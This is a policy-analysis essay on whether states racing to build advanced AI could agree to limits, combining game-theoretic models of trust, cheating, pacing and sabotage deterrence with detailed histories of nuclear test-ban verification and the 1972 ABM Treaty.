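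Each state should then prefer mutual restraint to anything else, and race only if it expects the other to. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. This is a trust dilemma, unlike the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the other does. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement.

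Mistrust can still start a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will race. It would not race if inspections cut the 20% to 5%, but it would also hold back if evidence raised the 10% to 25%.

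The trust dilemma assumes that both states are rational and well informed, and that they rank the outcomes in the same order. If B is instead confident of controlling its AI and thinks racing alone is worth 12, it will race whatever it expects A to do, so reassuring it about A's intentions would not change its choice. A, knowing that B will race, will race too. Katzke and Futerman could answer that B should still fear an attack by A, even if it does not fear its own AI. In that case the two states might rank the outcomes in the same order for different reasons.

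Doubts about the prize could have the same effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and mutual racing 2. They cut the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, but a state still does best by racing alone. They then cut the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring domination when a rival can steal the leading model or sabotage the project. After this second cut, racing is no longer the best response to every choice the rival could make. They warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order alone shows that a government could accept a limit because it thinks the prize is smaller than claimed, even if it isn't much afraid of disaster.

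### How sure a cheat would have to be

If B would like to race alone, an agreement depends on detecting B's racing early. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor that could prove what a chip has been doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They also work out when two states would keep to an agreement based on such chips.

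Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. If one side cheats, the other abandons the agreement once it finds out, and an unrestricted race follows. Both losing the race and suffering a disaster are worth 0. The agreement is stable if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of disaster) × (cheat's chance of winning) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth at most 1.5 times as much as complying with an agreement, and that an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% chance of disaster. A state would then need at least a 74% chance of winning before cheating was worthwhile. They think inspectors could detect violations quickly enough that a state would be very unlikely to have that good a chance. But if winning is worth twice as much as complying, the required chance falls to 56%.

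Aarne and Petrie base their 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which Roussel and colleagues also use to support 15%. The median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Aarne and Petrie go higher because respondents were allowing for possible cooperation between states and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war. They add that states wouldn't be negotiating seriously if the consensus estimate were very low. That argument is less persuasive when states disagree about the risk, because a government that fears disaster may be negotiating with one that has come for other reasons.

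The model uses one estimate of the chance of disaster for both sides. If A instead puts the chance at 30% and B at 2%, as before, A will cheat only if it is 95% sure of winning, while B needs to be only 68% sure. The agreement is therefore only as stable as B's commitment to it, so negotiators would have to design the inspections to deter B from cheating. A would have to accept more intrusive inspections than its own fear of disaster makes necessary.

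If a state thinks disaster is likely enough, cheating is irrational even if the state is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this cutoff at 1 divided by the value of winning, but their inequality gives 1 minus that fraction. When winning is worth 1.5, the cutoff is a one in three chance of disaster rather than two in three.

The same calculation applies to a state deciding whether to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might sign. But at their main values, racing would be worth 1.08 to that leader, slightly more than the agreement. To prefer signing, the leader would need to put the chance of disaster at about 17% or get a concession from the laggard.

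Their proposal for updating the rules on chips raises a similar problem. If every major power has to approve a new restriction, the power most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. But if the chips stop working unless every power renews the rules, the most cautious power can halt everyone's work. Powers that disagree about the risk will therefore also disagree about what should happen when they can't reach agreement, and each will want the default that suits its own estimate.

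### Letting a rival catch up

Roussel and colleagues' model and this one both reduce the race to very few decisions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can change speed at any time. The developers are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster rises as the most capable AI moves further ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

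In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only stable pattern if the risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and "pacing", in which the firms advance no faster than safety research, can be stable. If the risk is high, perpetual racing is not stable. The boundaries between these levels depend on how much a firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, and on how fast safety research moves. In one example, safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, and the boundaries are at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries.

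With a hazard rate of 0.9, the example falls between the boundaries. A leader gains by slowing down while its rival catches up if both then pace together. If the rival will race forever, the leader does better by racing immediately (a payoff of 0.3448) than by slowing down first and then racing (0.3396). Whether the leader is willing to wait therefore depends on what it expects to happen once the gap has closed.

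This makes a follower that races less alarming than in the Subversion world. Under the pacing strategy, the follower always races until it catches up, and the leader pauses to let it. This strategy fails if AI is already too far ahead of safety research, because the wait would be long and dangerous, and the leader does better by keeping its lead.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. When the risk is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, pacing holds only if this delay is short. When the risk is above the upper boundary, pacing holds however long the delay is, so two firms that fear disaster enough can do without close monitoring.

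Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms hold the same view of the hazard. If their views differ, a firm that puts the hazard below the lower boundary will expect to do better by racing than by pacing forever, however worried its rival is. Permanent pacing therefore requires both firms to see at least a moderate danger. In the example, estimates of 0.6 and 3 would allow permanent pacing, but 0.4 and 3 would not, even though the average hardly changes.

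### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A threat of sabotage might restrain a government that isn't afraid of AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that major powers may soon deter one another from seeking AI dominance because each could wreck the others' projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. They deny advocating attacks, and say they want to turn an existing vulnerability into stable deterrence.

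The threat of sabotage lowers what each side expects from racing. In the original case of the previous section's example, racing was worth 49 to A and 58.8 to B, which ruled out a deal. If both now see a one-in-four chance that sabotage will leave the race with no winner, those values drop to about 37 and 44. That leaves a bargaining range of 19, even though B still thinks a loss of control is only 2% likely.

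But B does have to believe the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it. Each must think its rival sees advanced AI as so dangerous, or so decisive, that the rival would risk a war to stop it. A government that considers such fears exaggerated may think the threat is a bluff. The threat can therefore work when the two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is, but only if they roughly agree on how far the more fearful side would go to stop it.

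Each side must also be able to see and damage what the other is building, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the milder forms will keep working. A well-funded project could use its own AI to find and repair software flaws, until only missiles could stop it. One side might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a dangerous model was training there, and start a nuclear crisis. Better algorithms would also keep reducing the need for large data centres, so sabotage could probably delay advanced AI but not prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study as a way to buy time.

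Researchers also disagree about how likely a preventive attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors' estimate at the high end. It proposes that the United States reduce the danger by showing that it would not use advanced AI to threaten other countries' survival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this would affect the winner's advantage, *W*. The laggard in the Subversion example raced because its threshold for matching a pause was 3.7, while *C* was 3. If the leader's assurances cut the laggard's expected loss from defeat by 30%, the threshold would fall to about 2.3 and the laggard would pause.

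Patell and Guest think modest assurances might be enough, because rivals aren't certain that AI can deliver a decisive advantage or that the United States would abuse one. A rival certain of both would be much harder to reassure. A government planning to dominate others could make the same promises and break them once it was strong enough, and a sincere government could lose office before then.

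## The nuclear test ban: seven inspections or three

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty requiring it, and the moratorium lasted nearly three years. They spent almost five years trying to negotiate a ban on all tests. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes their failure to doubts about detecting violations, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

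The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a ban for partly different reasons. Both faced public alarm about radioactive fallout, and that alarm had grown since an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. As Burr and Montford (2003) show in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, the United States also hoped to hold back China's efforts to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union worried that West Germany would get one.

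In the summer of 1958, experts from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to assess whether a test ban could be monitored. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The experts left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor warranted an on-site inspection.

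### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A bomb exploded in the air produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris that drifts across borders. Burying the bomb hides most of this evidence, leaving a distant country little to detect except the tremor. The physicists Brown and Bethe, in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, pointed out that underground testing, which was meant to eliminate fallout, might also be the best way to conceal a test.

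An explosion pushes the ground outwards, so every seismic station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. If the tremor is weak, though, background noise hides the first movement, and a few distant stations can't establish the pattern.

Inspectors could visit the area and look for things a seismograph can't record, such as drilling equipment, sunken ground or radioactive gas. But they would have a large area to search. Harold Brown, who advised the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that an inspection had a "very small" chance of success.

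By then American officials had also lost confidence in the Geneva experts' figures. After a series of underground tests in 1958, an Air Force office calculated that small Soviet earthquakes were much more common than the experts had assumed, so there would be more tremors that might be bombs. The White House's science advisers announced the finding in January 1959, and the Soviet delegation called it a diversion. The Soviets were right to dispute the numbers, because the Air Force had overestimated how many earthquakes there were "by a significant factor". Its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

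### The big hole

Cavity decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber, also undermined the Geneva figures. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong tremor. In a large enough chamber, the pressure on the walls is too low to crush them, so they flex and spring back, and the tremor is much weaker.

Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, estimated that a chamber in salt would make the signal about 300 times weaker than that of an ordinary test in Nevada's volcanic rock. Experiments with up to 2,000 pounds of conventional explosive supported the principle. In salt, the signal from a chamber was about 120 times weaker than that from a packed charge, and Latter attributed the rest of the difference to the type of rock. Even a chamber much too small for its charge cut the signal about thirtyfold.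 Latter concluded that a 20-kiloton bomb could go off undetected in existing cavities, though nobody had yet tried this with a nuclear weapon.

The hard part of muffling a test was digging the hole without anybody noticing. Robert Bacher, a physicist at Caltech, told officials in July 1959 that a fully muffled 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere roughly 125 metres across. Two weeks later, President Eisenhower's science adviser described a hypothetical 100-kiloton test muffled until it looked like half a kiloton. According to the faulty earthquake data, the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors of that size a year. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

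Edward Teller, an opponent of a ban who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, wanted to test small weapons. He argued that because underground tests could be muffled, or "decoupled", a ban had to exempt them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which applies this history to monitoring AI training, observes that decoupling was real but that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be and what would happen to a government caught trying it.

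### Inspectors or spies

Khrushchev feared that inspectors sent to the site of a tremor might see other things as well. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem with transparency.

His suspicion had some basis. Eisenhower and his advisers privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. The incident wrecked a Paris summit where the leaders might have settled the number of inspections. Late in 1962 the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who had been passing military secrets to the West.

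The two sides also disagreed about what inspection was for. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviets thought checks on their military without disarmament amounted to espionage. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev in December 1962 that he wasn't sure he fully understood why inspections gave the Soviet Union such difficulty.

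The Soviets preferred sealed automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, which needed no resident foreigners. The Americans accepted these as an addition to inspections but doubted that instruments alone could distinguish a test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted ten boxes on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered three.

### From a hundred inspections to seven

At first Moscow wanted a veto over every inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested instead a fixed annual number of visits that would need no vote. He thought a small number would be enough because the possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect" on anyone tempted to cheat. The table shows how the positions changed, drawing on Burr and Montford and on Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

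| Date | American position on inspections per year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials discuss 100 | "No large number" |
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Negotiators plan to avoid naming a number at first | None |

The Soviet offer of two or three inspections in late 1962 came partly from a misunderstanding, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, and the Soviets came away believing that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the "offer". Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide agreed. Khrushchev had thought his concession would settle the matter, but the Americans asked for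 more.

Science did influence the number of inspections the United States wanted. The American research programme Vela had found fewer earthquakes in the Soviet Union that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than officials had feared. In February 1963 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year and thought intelligence might explain as many as half of them, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963).

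But the research could not determine what fraction of those events inspectors needed to visit. In 1960 the Americans had arrived at 20 inspections by deciding to sample a fifth of the unidentified events above an agreed size. A fifth of Foster's 40 or 50 events is eight to ten, which may be a coincidence. Foster would have accepted six, and Kennedy had already authorised him to settle for five.

A rough calculation shows how much difference there was between three inspections and seven. Suppose a year has 50 suspicious events and six of them are tests, about as many as Foster thought it would take to turn one new device into a weapon. If inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one, three inspections have a 32% chance of catching at least one test, and seven have a 62% chance. If intelligence first rules out 25 of the innocent events, the chances rise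 to 58% and 90%. Three inspections with good intelligence are therefore almost as likely to catch a test as seven without it. If Brown was right about how rarely inspections would succeed, all four figures are far too high.

Whether 62% is enough to deter a cheat depends on how much a government would lose by being caught and how much harm a few hidden tests could do. Seismologists can't answer either question, so Daley treats both seven and three as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

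### What counts as adequate

According to Daley's summary, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues more generally in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, that monitoring technology does not by itself determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Detection limits and false-alarm rates narrow the range of reasonable answers, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They have to agree on this at home as well as with the rival, and Gallagher finds that American assumptions about verification made a stable agreement harder to reach.

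Officials and senators in Washington judged the test ban by different standards. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, would accept an imperfect verification system as long as it reasonably deterred cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted one that could not be evaded. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, thought the United States ran a greater risk without a ban than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about Soviet cheating, but they also wanted to keep testing to maintain American superiority, so better seismographs would not have satisfied them.

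New evidence did not lead the two governments to agree either. When Vela made detection easier, the Soviets concluded that inspections were unnecessary, and the Americans concluded that they needed fewer. But the technical doubts were more than a pretext. John McCone, the CIA director, believed that the Soviets could secretly run a useful series of tests by spreading them over several locations, and nobody could prove him wrong.

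A compromise on five inspections would probably not have produced a treaty, because the two sides still disagreed about procedures and Kennedy might have been unable to get such a treaty through the Senate. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 newspaper report in Papers Past, described another attempt, a pool of about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. But Khrushchev had already told the British ambassador in March that he would "add not a single one".

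### A ban on what outsiders could detect

The United States had proposed a narrower treaty several times since 1959. It would ban tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but not underground, and it needed no inspectors. When the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961, American acoustic sensors identified the first explosion almost at once.

Moscow rejected the idea until the summer of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the Soviet quarrel with China had deepened. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and agreed to negotiate a ban in the three environments. The negotiators finished the text in ten days. The Americans dropped a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a right to withdraw. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw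 Pact, but his foreign minister agreed not to make the test ban depend on it.

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, though their reasons still differed. Kennedy hoped it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and his envoy, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. McNamara assured the West German chancellor that the treaty would leave the United States with nuclear technology "which the Soviets will never be able to obtain". The treaty did not cover underground tests, so the governments did not have to agree on whether those were dangerous.

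The treaty also left the weapons laboratories with plenty of work. The Joint Chiefs supported it on four conditions: an "aggressive" underground programme, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. American officials began preparing higher-yield underground tests in the month of the signing.

### The underground tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It relied on national technical means, so neither side had to admit inspectors. But verifying a threshold requires estimating how big an explosion was, and the same bomb produces a stronger seismic signal in some kinds of rock than in others. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probably exceeding the limit, largely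 because American analysts had not allowed enough for the difference between Soviet and Nevadan geology.

The two governments addressed this directly in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Khrushchev had refused three visits a year 25 years earlier. New verification rules followed the experiment, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990. *The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article that shares its title with Gallagher's later book, credits the negotiations with changing attitudes towards Soviet compliance. It also accuses American opponents of a complete ban of exaggerating uncertainties in monitoring so that testing could continue.

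Meanwhile, an international Group of Scientific Experts had been meeting in Geneva since 1976 to design and test a shared seismic network, work that didn't have to wait for governments to agree on a ban. Daley notes that the group spent two decades developing ideas that went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion and allows an on-site inspection if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve. It is not in force because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first. The United States and China signed but have not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network already operates, but inspections cannot begin until the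 treaty takes effect.

### A first step or a relief valve

Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, described the partial ban as a first step towards a comprehensive one. On that view, it showed that the superpowers could agree on something, and so helped lead to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the later limits on testing. American arms control officials had predicted in early 1963 that a test ban would improve the chances of further measures against the spread of nuclear weapons.

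On a less favorable reading, the treaty removed the fallout that had alarmed the public but let the arms race continue underground. The United States carried out about 300 tests through 1962 and more than 700 afterwards, and the Soviet Union carried out about 220 and then nearly 500. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success but conclude that it made superpower weapons development easier, because underground tests became routine. Atmospheric testing also continued elsewhere, because France and China refused to sign. They carried out more than 70 such tests between them.

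The partial treaty probably did not prevent a comprehensive ban in 1963, since Khrushchev was refusing all inspections by then. The argument that it reduced pressure for a complete ban is more persuasive for the following decade, when testing continued with much less public opposition and the Joint Chiefs had a promise of an active test programme. A complete ban eventually became verifiable mostly through seismic research and Soviet willingness to admit foreign scientists, neither of which the partial treaty had required.

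## SALT I and the ABM Treaty: two doctrines, one agreement

In the test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union argued mostly about how to check on each other. When they turned to anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, they disagreed about whether the weapon was dangerous at all. They still signed a treaty in May 1972 that banned all but a token defence, and it lasted thirty years. The treaty came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which also produced a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles.

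### Two accounts of stability

Two American books from 1946 anticipated the disagreement. Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had existed to win wars, but that their chief purpose from then on "must be to avert them". William Borden thought a country could win a nuclear war, and foresaw missiles aimed at military targets and defences against enemy missiles. The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, cites both men as forerunners of the later debate among American strategists.

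Brodie's line of thought became assured destruction, the doctrine that stability rests on each side's ability to destroy the other even after an attack. If both sides can always do this, neither gains by striking first. Robert McNamara, defence secretary until early 1968, came to think that the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and wreck half of Soviet industry would deter Moscow.

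A defence of cities upsets this balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A owns 600 warheads, expects 250 of them to survive a surprise attack by B, and thinks 200 must reach B's cities for its threat to deter. B then installs interceptors that can stop 100. Only 150 of A's surviving warheads would now get through, so A has lost its deterrent even though B has added no offensive weapons. A can restore it by expanding to 720 warheads, of which 300 would survive. B may then want more interceptors to counter the 120 new warheads.

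The interceptors are also more useful to B if it attacks first. They would stop a sixth of A's full force, but two-fifths of what survived a surprise attack. In a crisis, this could tempt either side to strike first.

Opponents of an American system made a similar case at a White House meeting in January 1967, according to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967). They argued that missile defences would increase deaths in a nuclear war because each side tends to overbuild in response, as America had when it expanded its bomber force to counter Soviet anti-aircraft defences. They also saw no need for a defence against China. They thought the B-52 fleet was deterrent enough, since 4% of it could deliver forty 10-megaton weapons, which might cause 150 to 200 million Chinese casualties.

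Damage limitation is the doctrine that a state is safer when it can reduce the harm an enemy could do to it, by defences or by striking the enemy's weapons. It assumes that deterrence can fail. For example, an interceptor might stop a missile launched by accident, which a threat of retaliation can't do. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff used this kind of reasoning to support Nike-X, the American anti-missile system then in development. Hardly anyone in Washington thought Nike-X could stop an all-out Soviet attack, but the Chiefs argued that saving some lives and protecting part of the retaliatory force would justify the cost, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. McNamara replied that the Soviet Union would add just enough missiles to overwhelm the system, so the United States would spend billions of dollars without becoming safer.

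The disagreement was partly factual, over whether the enemy would respond to missile defences by building more missiles. It was also about values, since a supporter of assured destruction accepts a worse outcome if war comes in order to make war less likely. Striking the enemy's weapons limits damage only if it happens before the enemy fires them, so a state preparing to limit damage can look exactly like one preparing to attack.

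### The debate inside Moscow

The Soviet Union intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961, before the United States did, and then began building a defence around Moscow that the Americans called Galosh. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, remembers the leadership's position as "naively simple: defense is good, offense is evil".

His superior at the Foreign Ministry, Kirill Novikov, believed instead that an effective shield over the whole country was virtually impossible, and that trying to build one would provoke the Americans into adding more missiles. Since January 1964, American officials had been suggesting to Soviet diplomats and scientists that both countries give up missile defence, and Novikov had Timerbaev collect these suggestions. Around the beginning of 1966, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked for a thorough review. Aleksandr Shchukin,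 one of the main advocates of the Soviet missile defence system, then invited Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence.

In March 1966 Moscow told its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, to find out whether the Americans would limit defensive and offensive weapons together. Foster, at the US arms control agency, was unenthusiastic about combining them.

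Timerbaev wrote this decades later, after his side had won, and he dates American multiple-warhead missiles several years too early. But Dobrynin hinted at the same debate in August 1967, when he told an American diplomat in Moscow that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that no diplomat could dispute, according to a letter published by the National Security Archive (1967). Both doctrines therefore had supporters in both capitals. An agreement required only that supporters of a limit prevail in each country, not that one country convert the other.

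### Glassboro

When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited London in February 1967, the British foreign secretary asked him to consider halting missile defence. Kosygin called the idea "obscurantism and misanthropy". He had taken offence at McNamara's point that it costs less to add missiles than to stop them, and asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said mankind could live in peace if every country perfected its defences.

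Yet Kosygin also told the British that he fully understood how one side's defences lead the other to build up its offence, and that he did not want to develop ABM systems because they cost so much. *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), a State Department paper that draws on the British record, also reports his objection that governments would spend the savings from scrapping missile defence on offensive weapons. He thus accepted much of McNamara's reasoning about cause and effect but still thought it perverse to leave people undefended.

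Four months later, Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June. Johnson wanted to announce talks on missile defence. He said he had held back from authorising a full American system, which would cost $40 billion or more, so that the two countries could explore the question first.

*Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, by Read, extracts the exchanges on missile defence from the official record. Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons, not defences, were the root of the world's tensions. At lunch McNamara urged limits on both. Kosygin asked what mankind would gain from a ban on defences alone, and said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans would consider offence and defence together. McNamara answered that he was proposing exactly that. Kosygin was not reassured, and complained again about McNamara's speech on costs,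 which had persuaded him that the United States took a "commercial approach". In a fuller version in a declassified study at the Reagan Library, he called it a commercial approach to a moral problem.

Two days later Kosygin said again that the Americans seemed to want talks on defensive systems only. Johnson replied that he meant both offensive and defensive systems, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kosygin then said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

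By then the formal positions hardly differed, since Moscow had raised the idea of a package in 1966. The setting may have made things worse. Dobrynin thought the large lunch party had inhibited McNamara, who had not finished his presentation when the lunch ended. But Kosygin also had a practical reason to dislike a limit on defences alone. The United States had far more long-range missiles in 1967, and such a limit would have preserved that lead while stopping a programme in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Kosygin's moral objection and his country's interest both favoured rejecting it, so it is impossible to tell from the record which mattered more.

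That September McNamara announced a light American system to stop an attack by China, eight months after the White House had heard that the United States did not need one. He used much of the same speech to warn against a heavier system aimed at the Soviet Union.

### How the two sides changed places

In July 1968 the two governments announced talks on limiting offensive and defensive systems together. The Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia the following month delayed the talks until November 1969. According to Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap*, two former advisers to the US government, George Rathjens and George Kistiakowsky, warned before the talks began that the two countries' doctrines on offence and defence differed so much that negotiators would have great difficulty finding common ground.

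The two sides found agreement partly because the military balance had changed. The Soviet Union had nearly caught up in land-based missiles, and President Nixon had turned McNamara's light missile defence system into Safeguard, which was meant to protect American missile silos. By the end of 1970 the Soviets were proposing a treaty on missile defence alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive weapons too. Each side now held roughly the position it had attributed to the other at Glassboro. In May 1971 they agreed to concentrate on missile defence while also negotiating some offensive limits.

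Yuriy Lebedev, a Soviet military expert at the talks, described a gentler process. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he recalled that both delegations first wanted to deal with offensive weapons but came to realise that missile defence was the main problem. It may have felt that way to the delegates, but a government more easily realises that defences are the problem once its rival has started to build one.

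### The terms of 1972

The ABM Treaty banned each side from defending its whole national territory or building a base for such a defence. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. Each site could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres, according to the State Department's analysis. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that neither side could join them into a regional defence, according to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative). The treaty also banned the development of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

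The negotiators took particular care over radars. The treaty text (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy) permits two large phased-array radars and eighteen smaller ones at the site protecting missiles. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards, where they could detect an attack but would be poorly placed to guide interceptors across the interior. A country might build interceptors in secret, but a radar the size of a large building takes years to construct, and satellites can detect the work. The radar limits therefore lengthened the response window, the time a party has to act before a breakout becomes decisive.

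In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Anti Ballistic Missile Treaty*, 2017). The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow. The United States kept a site at a missile field in North Dakota, but closed it within months of making it fully operational. Each choice fitted that government's doctrine, since the Americans protected the weapons they would retaliate with and the Soviets protected a city and their leaders. A hundred interceptors could not have saved Moscow from an American attack, but they might have stopped a small one from China, Britain or France. American notes from May 1972, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), list this protection among the treaty's benefits to the Soviets.

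A former American official interviewed by the Boston broadcaster WGBH remembered an intelligence estimate that the Soviets would have 12,000 strategic defence sites by 1975, and considered the reduction to 100 a great accomplishment. The comparison overstates what the treaty achieved, because 12,000 was a forecast and Kosygin had been complaining about the cost of missile defence since 1967.

The second document, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and capped those on submarines. It allowed the Soviet Union more of both.

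| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | About 1,618 (American estimate) |
| Submarine launchers, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads per missile | No limit | No limit |

The Americans could accept fewer launchers than the Soviets because they had about three times as many long-range bombers and were already putting several warheads on each missile.

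Neither agreement gave anyone a right to inspect. Each side relied on national technical means, such as satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or to conceal weapons deliberately. A Standing Consultative Commission met in private to discuss doubts about compliance. This avoided the dispute over inspections that had stalled the test-ban talks, but only because the agreements limited things that satellites could count, such as silos, submarines and radars. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet government denied a violation for six years, then admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down.

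### What the agreements left open

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile deliver several warheads to different targets. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. In April 1970 the Americans proposed to ban both testing and deployment of MIRVs, but also demanded inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let them catch up and left the Americans with no way to verify compliance. Each proposal suited the side that made it. The United States began to deploy MIRVs that June, while the talks were under way, and the Soviet Union first tested its own in 1973.

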